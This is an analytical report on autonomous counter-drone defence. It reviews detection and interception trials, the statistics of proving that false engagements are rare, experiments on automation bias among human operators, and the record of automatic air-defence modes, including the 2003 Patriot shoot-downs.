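*On Onboard LiDAR-based Flying Object Detection* (Vrba, Walter and colleagues, 2025) describes software that uses lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. The software, from the Czech Technical University in Prague, divides the space around the interceptor into cubes 25 centimetres wide. A pulse that passes through a cube is evidence that the cube is empty, and a reflection from inside it is evidence that something is there. When a cluster of reflections comes from space already marked as empty with high confidence, the software classifies the cluster as a flying object.

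At 20 metres, this lidar method detected a small drone almost every time and located it to within about 20 centimetres in 20 milliseconds. In six minutes of outdoor flying, at distances of up to 55 metres, it missed the drone more often than it had in simulation. Vrba and colleagues suspect that the real airframe reflected less laser light than the simulated one. They also show that an error of 0.05 radians (about three degrees) in the interceptor's estimate of its own orientation shifts the measured position of an object 100 metres away by about 5 metres. Lidar of this kind is therefore useful in the last second or two of a chase, and another sensor has to guide the interceptor to that range.

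### Telling a drone from everything else

SCOUT also offers a small test of how well software detects a drone model it was not trained on. Yousuf and colleagues first trained their detector on 184,400 images from four public collections, none of which included the DJI Neo. The detector scored 0.878 on a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1 and counts a detection as correct if the box drawn around the drone sufficiently overlaps the true box. After further training on 3,494 images of the Neo, it scored 0.955. On a stricter version of the measure, which rewards closer-fitting boxes, the score rose from 0.600 to 0.824.

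Part of that gain came from learning the lighting in the hall, so the effect of the unfamiliar model alone was probably smaller. But the Neo is an ordinary consumer quadcopter that looks much like the drones in the training images. A serious attacker might fly a home-made aircraft with an odd shape, which would be a harder test.

Distance reduces accuracy in a different way, because a sensor gets little data from a far-off object. Vrba and colleagues trained PointNet++, a neural network for three-dimensional data, to tell whether a cluster of lidar reflections came from a drone or the background. It did no better than chance on clusters of fewer than 40 reflections, and with their lidar and target, 40 reflections corresponded to a drone about 6 metres away. Cameras see much farther, but they also have trouble at close range. Yousuf and colleagues found that in the last moments of an approach,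 when an interceptor would most need the detector, the drone's image grew so fast and blurred so much that the detector's confidence fell.

The same lidar study shows with real data how false alarms can far outnumber correct detections when harmless objects are much more common than drones. On 1,213 test scans, PointNet++ correctly labelled 99.7 per cent of background points and found about half of the drone points, but only 4 per cent of the points it labelled "drone" were correct. For the map-based method, 93 per cent of "drone" labels were correct, though it found only 62 per cent of the drone points in those scans. It had found 97 per cent on another set of scans from the same collection. This method involves no training, so the drop cannot come from memorising one set, and the scans themselves must have differed. A buyer who saw only the 97 per cent result would have greatly overestimated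 the method.

Neither lidar result shows whether an object is a drone or a bird. The map-based method detects anything that enters previously empty space, including gulls. To tell them apart, a site needs other evidence, such as a camera image or the radar signature of spinning rotors. The poor identification results in the American product tests described earlier suggest that identification is still the weakest of the first three steps.

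### Hitting it

*Planar-Sector LOS Guidance for Interception of Agile Targets with Lifting-Wing Quadcopters* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a count of hits and misses, which is less common. The team, mostly from Beihang University in Beijing, hung a balloon beneath a quadcopter and sent a winged quadcopter to strike it outdoors, in winds of 3 to 8 metres per second. The interceptor steered by its own camera and computer. In the harder runs, a pilot flew the towing drone at 6 to 8 metres per second along a freely chosen path, and the balloon swung beneath it.

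The interceptor's camera is fixed to its airframe, and a quadcopter has to tilt to accelerate, so every hard manoeuvre moves the target in the picture. An earlier guidance rule kept the target inside a cone around the centre of view, which in many directions reduced the interceptor's available thrust by up to half. Liu and colleagues noticed that expert drone pilots keep a target centred from left to right but let it drift up and down, and they designed their guidance law to do the same. Processing the picture also takes 0.13 to 0.16 seconds, by which time a target at 8 metres per second has moved about 1.2 metres. The software therefore stores the interceptor's recent motion, corrects its estimate as of the moment the picture was taken, and then works forward to the present.

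Against moving targets, the interceptor hit 7 times out of 8 from 30 to 50 metres, 6 out of 8 from 50 to 70 metres, and 3 out of 5 from farther away. The longest successful chase covered 138 metres. The paper gives an overall rate of 71 per cent for moving targets, but its counts come to 16 out of 21, or 76 per cent. These are respectable results for a cheap aircraft with one camera, but a typical commercial drone flies two or three times as fast as the towing drone. A target flying at 20 metres per second would move about 3 metres during the same processing delay.

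Vrba and colleagues have also put their lidar system on an interceptor, called Eagle.One, that catches drones in a net. They report that it reliably captured a manoeuvring target flying at up to 5 metres per second, but they do not say how many attempts it made. They illustrate the difficulty of the task with a 2020 robotics contest, held in a controlled setting, in which only 4 of 22 expert teams intercepted the target. They also cite a review of the field as it stood in 2021, which rated autonomous counter-drone systems in general at 6 on a readiness scale of 9, meaning "potential demonstrated", and manually operated ones at 7.

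According to Fortem Technologies' *Fortem's AI-powered SkyDome® Neutralizes Drone Swarm With Zero Collateral Damage* (2026), five of the American firm's interceptors captured five incoming drones in one live test, while its software planned, ordered and coordinated the interceptions without human involvement and kept the interceptors out of one another's way. This is the closest any of these trials comes to full autonomy against several intruders. The interceptor is already past the laboratory stage, as the Pentagon's counter-drone task force had chosen it for purchase a month earlier. But the attacking drones flew pre-programmed missions and did not react, and Fortem does not give their speed, the weather or the number of earlier attempts. Thales, the French defence company, presented NATO with a more cautious design, a defensive swarm that keeps an operator in the loop and was tested on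 up to five intruders in simulation and two in the air.

Public demonstrations are less flattering and therefore more informative. In May 2026, Ruitenberg watched several European start-ups show interceptors to officers and officials at the Sēlija training area (*At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses mark Europe's counter-drone*, 2026). An interceptor from the Latvian firm Eraser missed its target, which flew back unharmed, but a later attempt succeeded. Nordic Air Defence's Kreuger 100 hit, missed and hit again. Origin Robotics' Blaze found its target by radar, closed in with its own camera and destroyed it, but a person decided whether to set off the warhead. Lithuania's army also had mixed results in October 2025 when it tried heavy machine guns, missiles and small piloted drones against fast targets, writing that "some work the first time, some don't" (quoted in Gosselin-Malo, *Lithuania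 tests firearms, Swedish missiles against high-speed drones*, 2025).

With so few attempts, luck strongly affects the observed hit rates. The last column of the table shows the lowest true hit rate consistent with each result at 95 per cent confidence, assuming the attempts were independent.

| Trial | Hits | True hit rate could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, towing drone hovering | 9 of 10 | 61% |
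| Liu and colleagues, towing drone moving | 16 of 21 | 56% |
| Liu and colleagues, moving, 70 m or more | 3 of 5 | 19% |
| Fortem Technologies, five against five | 5 of 5 | 55% |
| Kreuger 100, as reported by Ruitenberg | 2 of 3 | 14% |
| Eraser, as reported by Ruitenberg | 1 of 2 | 3% |

Fortem's perfect score is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, especially because all five interceptors depended on the same software. Showing that an interceptor hits at least 80 per cent of the time takes 14 hits in a row, and showing 95 per cent takes 59. Target drones cost a few thousand dollars each, so these tests are affordable and a buyer could reasonably insist on them.

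A larger gap is that these trials left the decision about what to attack almost untested, although they convincingly automated the last of the five steps from detection to engagement. In the Drexel, Prague and Beijing experiments, people had chosen the target before anything took off, and Fortem mentions no harmless aircraft among the five attackers. A system that attacked everything in the air would therefore have scored perfectly.

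### From the range to a working site

Much of NATO's testing in 2026 concerned whether different manufacturers' equipment could work together. This matters even at a single site, where a radar from one firm often has to direct an interceptor from another. About 300 people and 40 companies met in the Netherlands in May to test this, according to NCIA's *Allies and industry test the latest counter-drone technology during NATO exercise* (2026), an account by the alliance's communications agency. The systems that performed best went to Latvia in August to test whether they helped troops and commanders make decisions (NCIA, 2026).

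An exercise at Oulu in Finland took place between the two, and jamming and false navigation signals from outside the exercise disturbed the equipment. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Advances Counter-UAS Integration Through LCI-X Crucible 2-26 in Finland* (2026) reports that the organisers welcomed the disturbance because it showed how systems behave under real interference. The report covers data sharing and coordination but gives no figures for drones stopped. A network may share tracks perfectly even when the tracks are wrong, so success at Oulu is little evidence about false engagements.

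The series ended in Latvia in October 2026. Cazalet (2026), in *Destroying 9 million drones a year*, photographed a target built to resemble a Shahed-136, the Iranian-designed one-way attack drone, after an interceptor had struck it. The target was still gliding, losing height over a long distance. If a damaged aircraft travels five metres forward for every metre it drops, one struck at a height of 1,000 metres comes down 5 kilometres further on. Trials therefore need to define a hit before anyone compares their hit rates. For defending a site, it is useful to count a hit only if the intruder comes down outside the area where it could do harm, which is a stricter test than contact.

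The Latvian range also differs from most places that need protecting. Ruitenberg describes a 2 by 2 kilometre clearing surrounded by pine forest. *UAS and C-UAS tested at NATO Innovation Range in Latvia* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that companies and soldiers tested drones and counter-drone systems there for five days in March. The range is a sensible place to fire warheads, but it has none of the traffic, buildings and radio noise of an airport.

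Trials at airports are older and mostly do not involve force. The FAA tested detection equipment at several American airports in 2016 and 2017, and reported more radio interference than it had expected and many false alarms. Its later programme, at Atlantic City and other airports, also tests whether counter-drone equipment disturbs navigation, communications or air traffic control. Interpol brought 17 systems to Oslo's main airport for three days in September 2021. These trials are too old to show how well current products perform, but the difficulty they exposed remains because airports are still full of transmitters and moving metal.

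The American trial with the most attackers took place in June 2024, when the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office, the predecessor of the present task force, sent up to 50 drones at once against defence systems in the Arizona desert. Its officials concluded that a defence needs several layers because no single product could deal with everything.

Results from these events are hard to compare because each organiser chose its own targets, distances and definition of success. The European project COURAGEOUS tried to fix this with a common test method, published as CEN Workshop Agreement 18150. The method uses scenarios based on places such as airports and prisons, and covers detection, tracking and identification but not effectors. Removing the operator from a site's defences would require a similar method for testing the decision to engage, with harmless aircraft in every scenario and a penalty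 for attacking them.

### Opponents who learn, and equipment that ages

A hit rate or an error rate is an average over the cases that the organisers chose, and an attacker will choose differently. If a system stops 99 per cent of the approaches in a trial, the 1 per cent it misses may all share some feature. An opponent who discovers that feature will use it every time, and the system's success rate against that opponent may fall close to zero. Major Modris Kairišs, who runs Latvia's centre for autonomous systems, told Ruitenberg that drone technology is "a couple of steps ahead" of the defences, and that the defender has to succeed every time while the attacker needs only one drone to get through.

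Deception can target the sensors or the software that interprets their data. An opponent may try to hide a drone, make it resemble something harmless, or fill the operator's display with objects that aren't there. Just as worrying for a fully autonomous site, an opponent who can make a friendly or civilian aircraft look hostile may get the defence to attack it. People can be fooled in these ways too, as happened in the Jordan case, but they may question something that looks odd, while most classifiers return the most likely label.

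The usual protection is to require several kinds of evidence to agree. SCOUT includes a simple check of this kind, which rejects a detection if the supposed drone has jumped implausibly far since the last frame and the detector is no more confident than it was in recent frames. Over 1,827 frames, the check removed all 30 false detections and one true one. But those false detections came from chance effects of lighting and background, and the check has not been tested against someone trying to defeat it. Pre-programmed targets and swinging balloons can't adapt to a defence, so such a test requires a separate team whose job is to beat it, with time to study it and freedom to change tactics between runs.

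Staged trials also leave out most harmless traffic, some of which is too unusual for a test designer to think of including. In the spring of 2026, several Ukrainian attack drones entered Latvian airspace, apparently because Russian jamming had diverted them, and Latvia was unable to challenge them. Such a drone belongs to a friendly country and is not meant to attack Latvia, but it carries a warhead and may be heading for a fuel depot, so stopping it may well be right. A trial that classed every object as either hostile or harmless would have no correct label for it.

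A site defence has to work through winter nights with nobody nearby, but the longest of these exercises lasted only about two weeks. Even if a system ran for two weeks (336 hours) without a fault, that would show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that faults come at least 112 hours apart on average, which could still mean up to about 78 faults a year. When an operator is present, most such faults are a nuisance, because someone notices the frozen screen or the fogged lens. Without an operator, the site may be undefended until the next inspection or, worse, the system may go on engaging targets with a misaligned sensor. Running the system for months with the weapons disconnected would find many of these faults cheaply.

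### Proving that a mistake is rare

The peacetime site in the previous section needed software that wrongly marks no more than 1 harmless track in 100,000 as hostile. Let e be the true chance of such a mistake on any one track. If the tracks are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a mistake is (1 − e)^n. A clean test supports the claim that e is below a given limit, at 95 per cent confidence, when software exactly at the limit would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing. That requires

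n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e), or roughly 3/e

With e at 1 in 100,000, this gives the 300,000 error-free tracks mentioned earlier. SCOUT's 1,827 frames without a false detection would support an upper limit of about 1 in 600 per frame, even on the generous assumption that the frames are independent.

Good software can also fail such a test by bad luck. If its true error rate is 1 in a million, a tenth of what the site can accept, it still has a 26 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 300,000 tracks. A longer test that allows a few errors reduces this risk. A test of 630,000 tracks with up to two mistakes allowed supports the same limit on the error rate, and the same software would pass it 97 per cent of the time.

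Assuming that errors are independent makes the test too small, because errors come in clusters. If the software mistakes one goose for an attack drone, it will probably do the same with the rest of the flock. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tracks in a cluster and ρ measures how alike they are. With 20 tracks per cluster and a modest ρ of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the test needs about 870,000 tracks instead of 300,000.

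In principle, a site can collect test data by letting the software monitor real traffic with the weapons disconnected and logging every engagement it would have ordered. Engineers can replay those recordings after each software update instead of starting again. They must keep some recordings out of the tuning process, because software will do well on the tracks it was tuned on. Replays also can't show whether a pilot would have responded to a warning or turned away.

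A low average error rate across all harmless tracks can conceal a dangerously high rate for a rare kind. If one track in a thousand is a medical helicopter, a test of 300,000 tracks contains about 300 helicopters. Even if the software attacks none of them, the test shows only that it would attack fewer than 1 helicopter in 100. Showing that it would attack fewer than 1 in 100,000 would require 300,000 helicopter tracks, and a site that sees ten a year would need 30,000 years to collect them. No programme of trials will collect that many by 2035. A fixed rule that stops the software from engaging anything large enough to carry a person is much easier to test, because it depends on measuring an object's size, not on guessing its pilot's intent.

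## Experiments on people who confirm or supervise

A person at the console might catch the rare errors that no affordable trial of the software can rule out. How much a site loses by removing that person depends on how many of those errors people catch in practice. Most of the useful experiments tested students, cadets or volunteers on simulated targets, and the main research on working crews concerns the American Patriot missile system.

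### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. It produces errors of commission, when an operator acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, when an operator does nothing because the machine raised no alarm.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that people often deferred to a robot whose advice was random. Participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked as showing enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, which they had to recall. The robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67 per cent in an online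 version. In the laboratory, 72 per cent of first answers were right, but only 54 per cent of final answers were right when the robot had disagreed. Online, the figures were 65 and 41 per cent, the second of which is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

In an experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), AI advice misled cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, much less often than members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After getting an opinion from an AI or a human analyst, they could change their answer. On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. When the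 advice was wrong, the rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

Training may explain part of that gap, but the public were also poor at telling the aircraft apart, which gave them good reason to take advice. They got 52 per cent of the practice pictures right, compared with 77 per cent for the cadets and the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The adjusted rates allow for practice scores, however, so skill is probably not the whole explanation.

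The much larger gap between the two experiments probably comes from what participants could check. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide to its features, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a picture. An operator with a clear camera image is in roughly the cadets' position, but one who has only the software's symbol is closer to Holbrook's participants. The earlier calculation assumed that a reviewer catches 90 per cent of the software's easy errors and 20 per cent of its hard ones. Neither experiment measured those rates directly, but together they make a large difference between them plausible.

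Operators at real consoles may show more automation bias than the participants in either experiment. The participants gave their own answer before hearing the advice, and Holbrook and colleagues suggest this kind of delay as a remedy for overtrust. A counter-drone display usually shows the software's label from the start. The advice in the experiments was also wrong about half the time. An earlier review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Improving the software may therefore make operators more likely to miss its remaining errors.

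### Rejecting good advice

The opposite error, called algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice when it is right. At a protected site, overruling a correct "hostile" label can let an intruder through (a leaker), and overruling a correct "friendly" label can lead to a false engagement.

Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and members of the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure probably overstates their aversion to it. Each participant saw five easy pictures, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so the 702 members of the public should have produced about 1,560 easy trials with AI advice. The comparison contains 1,592, so it seems to cover every such trial, including those in which the participant was already right and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate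 distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of alerts about cyber-attacks on drones, is more informative because it measures both how often good advice corrects a wrong first answer and how often people keep a right one against bad advice.

Asking operators whether they trust the machine is no substitute for measuring what they do. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of military ethical decisions, participants often said they distrusted a computer's moral advice, and none reported following it blindly. Yet Holbrook's robot told participants that it could be wrong, and most of them still gave way when it disagreed. (Moral advice may also arouse more suspicion than advice about what is in a picture.)

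### What the display tells the operator

Information about an adviser's reliability seems to help people who know how to use it. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when told the adviser had been thoroughly tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told testing was still under way. Members of the public changed theirs at almost the same rate either way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group.

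A single accuracy figure is not enough, because software fails more often in some conditions than in others. In an experiment with a simulated submarine periscope, 98 students identified ships with an aid that was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (2023) found that meaningful communication helped the students match their trust to the aid's reliability, and that superficially humanlike features did not. This suggests that a counter-drone console should warn its operator when fog makes the classifier unreliable.

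Longer explanations are less promising. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the best designs prompt people to verify the advice themselves, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. An operator with 12 seconds also has little time to read an explanation. It may be safer to display the evidence without a recommendation. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) describes a flight-simulator experiment in which imperfect automation did more harm when it recommended a decision than when it only supplied information. But in a command-and-control experiment in the same paper, people decided faster with reliable automation than manually, an advantage that disappeared when the automation was unreliable.

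### How many tracks one person can judge

A heavy workload can cancel the benefit of a second opinion. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, gave volunteers a simulated radar screen. The volunteers clicked on a track to see its speed, altitude, origin and other data, then followed a decision tree to label it hostile or not. Following the tree correctly catches 87 per cent of hostile tracks and mislabels 4.6 per cent of harmless ones. The volunteers took 9 to 15 seconds per track.

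The volunteers received 6, 9, 12 or 15 tracks every two minutes, and the system randomly labelled any they did not finish. Their results roughly fitted a simple model in which a person judges ten tracks at 12 seconds each and the rest are labelled at random. With 15 tracks, that model gives a hit rate of 75 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent. The experiment's software, using a cruder decision tree, scored 81 and 18 per cent, so an overloaded person was no better than the software they were supposed to improve on. The true effect of overload may be worse, because Kaza and colleagues discarded the results of 10 of their 28 volunteers for completing less than 55 per cent of the tracks.

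They then tested a way of using the person's time better. For each of 30 tracks, the software estimated the probability p that it was hostile. It compared the expected loss if it decided alone with the expected loss if it passed the track to a person. With a loss of 8 for a false alarm and 12 for a miss,

software's expected loss = the smaller of 8(1 − p) and 12p

person's expected loss = 8(1 − p)f + 12p(1 − h)

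where h is the person's hit rate and f their false-alarm rate at the current workload. For a doubtful track, with p at 0.4, the software's expected loss is 4.8 and an unhurried person's is about 0.8, so the person should decide. With p at 0.95, the software's loss is 0.4 and the person's is 1.5, so passing the track on makes matters worse. The software referred the tracks with the most to gain, rarely more than nine of the 30. With a second group of volunteers, this clearly reduced total losses compared with sending people seven tracks chosen without looking at the data.

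As noted earlier, one weakness of the method is that a person and the software may err on the same tracks. But it also shows a weakness in ordinary human confirmation, because an operator who must approve every engagement spends time on the tracks the software is most certain about and has less time for the doubtful ones.

### Watching, and taking over

Supervision takes a different skill, because the operator has to notice that something has gone wrong and then act. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested this with students in a simulated air traffic control task. For half of the students, the software highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths and the student decided which pairs to separate, which is close to human confirmation. For the others, the software separated the aircraft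 itself and the student stepped in only when it failed, as under human supervision. The software missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts in both versions.

Students whose software did more of the work were slower to resolve the conflicts it missed. This fits an earlier meta-analysis, which found that more automation improves routine performance and lowers workload but leaves people less aware of the situation and worse at taking over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In both groups, students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when they were more tired or had a heavier workload than usual. The findings on trust were less consistent. Students caught more missed conflicts when their trust was above their own average, but a previous experiment by Griffiths and colleagues had linked rising trust with slower responses.

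Those students were busy throughout, because they also had to accept aircraft into their sector and hand them on. A guard at a quiet site has the harder task of vigilance, or staying attentive while almost nothing happens. The peacetime site in the earlier calculation has 10 hostile tracks a year and about 1,100 eight-hour shifts. An operator who works 220 of those shifts would see about two real attackers and about 20 false alarms a year, and would learn that most alarms are false.

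People differ in how much they rely on an aid. *Training SONAR spatial interpretation using virtual reality* (2025) found over-reliance in only some participants, so testing each operator may be more useful than assuming that every operator is average.

### John Hawley and the Patriot crews

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with the Patriot system for more than 35 years. After Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, Major General Michael Vane asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recounts how his team then spent much of 2004 reading records, interviewing people who knew the system, and watching crews train and operate. The investigation had no control group, so it cannot isolate causes as an experiment can, but the team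 studied professionals using the real weapon.

The team concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively and had not prepared crews to oversee it. Training rewarded correct drills, which are little help when the software mislabels a track. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) set the standard that a decision whether to fire must result from conscious problem solving, not from going along with the machine. An operator who approves every recommendation without thinking fails that standard, even if the system can't fire without them. Hawley later wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system".

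Better training would take a long time. The 2006 report cites estimates that a novice needs 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert at a complex job, and 10,000 hours by a stricter definition. During practice, a coach must explain why each decision was good or bad, and the scenarios must contain surprises. The US Navy began its own research after one of its cruisers shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. After more than ten years, it reached similar conclusions and added that crews must train as teams. Simulators can supply more attackers in a week than a quiet site sees in years, though Hawley warns that the extreme situations in which human judgement matters most are the hardest to simulate.

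The Army adopted part of this advice. It taught crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications, but it did not substantially lengthen their training, and it moved people on before they became fully proficient. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of upgraded software, especially when events did not go as planned. The Patriot experience therefore shows that modest changes in training are not enough, but not whether the full programme would have worked.

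### Approval, veto and silence

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a widely used scale of ten levels of automation, in which confirmation and supervision are one step apart. At level five, the computer acts if the operator approves. At level six, it gives the operator a limited time to veto and then acts. At level seven, it acts and informs the operator afterwards. In practice, a level-six system works like a level-seven one if the operator needs more time than the veto period allows.

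Kaza's volunteers took 9 to 15 seconds to judge a track, but the interceptor in the earlier example hits after 7.5 seconds. Someone who began judging the track only at launch would usually decide too late to call the interceptor back, and a cannon shell can't be called back at all.

A useful veto therefore has to come before launch. If 45 seconds are available, the software can announce its target, wait 30 seconds and then fire. But a drone flying at 40 metres per second covers 1.2 kilometres of the sensor's range during that wait, just as it would during 30 seconds of human confirmation. Supervision saves time only if the software fires without waiting, which makes the veto much less useful.

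The remaining difference is what the system does when the operator does not respond. The better default depends on the site's threshold for firing, worked out earlier. The system should hold fire at the peacetime airport, where the threshold is high, but usually engage at the besieged power station, where it is very low, except against anything that might carry people.

People may also use approval and veto controls differently, because approving an attack is an act and failing to veto one is an omission. Psychological research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. An operator might therefore fail to veto a doubtful attack that they would have refused to approve. The West Point experiment could not measure errors of omission, so the cadets' good results are not evidence that they would use a veto well.

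Grigoraș and Mușat (2025), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements*, propose moving the human decision to an earlier step. An operator would confirm, with AI help, that a track is hostile, and the system would then choose the weapon and engage. Grigoraș and Mușat report no experiment, and automation bias could still affect the identification. But the operator would make the decision at the step that allows the most time for it, and would not have to approve each weapon separately.

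### Whether a confirmer improves the decision

Sceptics argue that a nominal confirmer adds delay, improves little and takes the blame. Holbrook's results support the claim that people defer to bad advice, and Kaza's show how quickly people lose their advantage when overloaded. In the Patriot case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had not stopped the second engagement in 2003, although Hawley thought the crews had done what they were trained to do and that the board was judging with hindsight.

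Defenders of human judgement reply that these are failures of design and training. The cadets resisted most wrong advice, and Kaza's volunteers did better when the software chose their cases well. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) also offers some support. It describes an experiment in which AI assistance improved military intelligence analysts' assessments under time pressure and brought their probability estimates closer to those of experts. But the benefit was limited when the information was ambiguous or contradictory, which is when a site would most need its operator.

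How much weight these results deserve depends on how closely the participants and their tasks resemble a crew on watch.

| Experiment | Participants | How often the machine was wrong | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 in the laboratory, 423 online | Advice was random | No limit on each decision |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 members of the public | About half of the advice | 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft |
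| Kaza and colleagues | 32 volunteers whose results counted | No advice shown | Two-minute rounds, with rests |
| Griffiths and colleagues | 204 students | Missed 6 of 30 conflicts | Three half-hour sessions |

Students and online volunteers probably accept bad advice more readily than a trained crew would. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Most of the nine used paid online workers, or experts doing tasks outside their own jobs. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that matched their jobs. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedure.

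The experiments probably overstate how vigilant real crews would be. The longest task was over in an afternoon, and participants knew that something would happen. A crew in its third month of quiet nights may do worse than fresh students, and the Patriot crews made errors despite being professionals. The experiments therefore support keeping a person who has independent evidence, ten seconds or more for each track, and few enough tracks to use that time. They give little support for keeping a person who has only the software's symbol and a button. A site could test its operators by disconnecting the weapons, adding simulated tracks with wrong labels to ordinary shifts, and counting how many the operators catch.

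## The record of automatic air defence since 1980

Since about 1980, crews have supervised air-defence weapons that can fire without human confirmation. The weapons were first used on ships, and later to defend army camps, air bases and cities. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that at least 89 armed forces operate air-defence systems, many of which have an automatic mode. The known false engagements in automatic mode have killed few people, while shoot-downs in which crews apparently made the decision have killed hundreds. This comparison overstates the safety of automatic modes, because crews mostly use them where there is little else to hit by mistake.

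### How the automatic modes choose targets

An automatic mode must be switched on by the captain of a ship, an officer acting on the captain's authority, or, in a land battery, the officers in charge of the engagement. The software then fires at any track that meets a list of conditions, and the crew can order it to stop. Humans supervise the system only while somebody is watching and has time to intervene.

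Phalanx is a radar-guided 20 mm gun that covers the last mile or so around a ship. The US Navy ordered it as a last-ditch defence after anti-ship missiles sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* in 1967, as Naval Gazing's *Phalanx* (2021) recounts. Its computer checks whether an object is closing on the ship, whether its speed lies between set limits and whether it could still turn and hit the ship. Phalanx can't query an aircraft to check whether it is friendly, so the crew has to keep friendly aircraft out of its reach or switch the automatic mode off. Bode and Watts report that several comparable weapons take about six seconds from detection to firing. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 1.8 kilometres in that time. If an operator needed ten more seconds to confirm, the missile would travel another 3 kilometres, which is more than the gun's effective range.

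Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers, covers a much larger area. Its crew can write rules in advance that select which tracks to engage by speed, height, range, bearing and identity. In the most automatic setting, the ship fires at any track that matches an active rule unless somebody stops it. A captain can therefore let the system fire automatically at low, fast missiles from one direction while requiring human confirmation before it fires at any aircraft.

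Defences against rockets and mortars can use a better filter, the predicted point of impact. Nothing steers a mortar bomb after it leaves the tube, so a radar that tracks it briefly can calculate where it will land. The US Army mounts Phalanx on trailers to shoot down rockets and mortar bombs, and loads it with shells that destroy themselves in the air so that those that miss don't fall on people. Israel's Iron Dome applies the same calculation to longer-range rockets and engages only those heading for an area that Israel has chosen to defend. According to most Israeli descriptions, an operator controls the launch, though little is public about how the system's settings divide the work between operator and machine. Patriot crews in Iraq also used predicted impact points in 2003, leaving six Iraqi missiles alone because of where they were going to land, according to a US spokesperson cited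 in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it can't fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it, and the crew can still abort the missile in flight. Hawley, the psychologist who investigated the Patriot crews, learned from one of the manufacturer's engineers that the automatic logic came from Safeguard, an American defence of the 1970s against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was designed to intercept missiles at the edge of space, where there was almost nothing else to hit. Patriot works lower, among aircraft, and the Army at first instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. They began using it in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to control each step. Hawley's main complaint is that the mode is nearly all-or-none,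 with few points at which an operator can influence what the software does next.

### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Patriot batteries were sent to the Iraq war in 2003 to stop ballistic missiles. They were not generally tasked with engaging aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

Early on 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic challenge that a friendly aircraft's identification equipment should answer, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. This account comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*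 (2004).

Hawley recounts that commanders then wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody brought a launcher to ready. On 2 April the display showed a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare for a launch. The first available launcher fired automatically, and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

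| Kind of cause | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and equipment | The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault unknown to its crew. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US. | Radar interference produced a missile track where there was no missile. |
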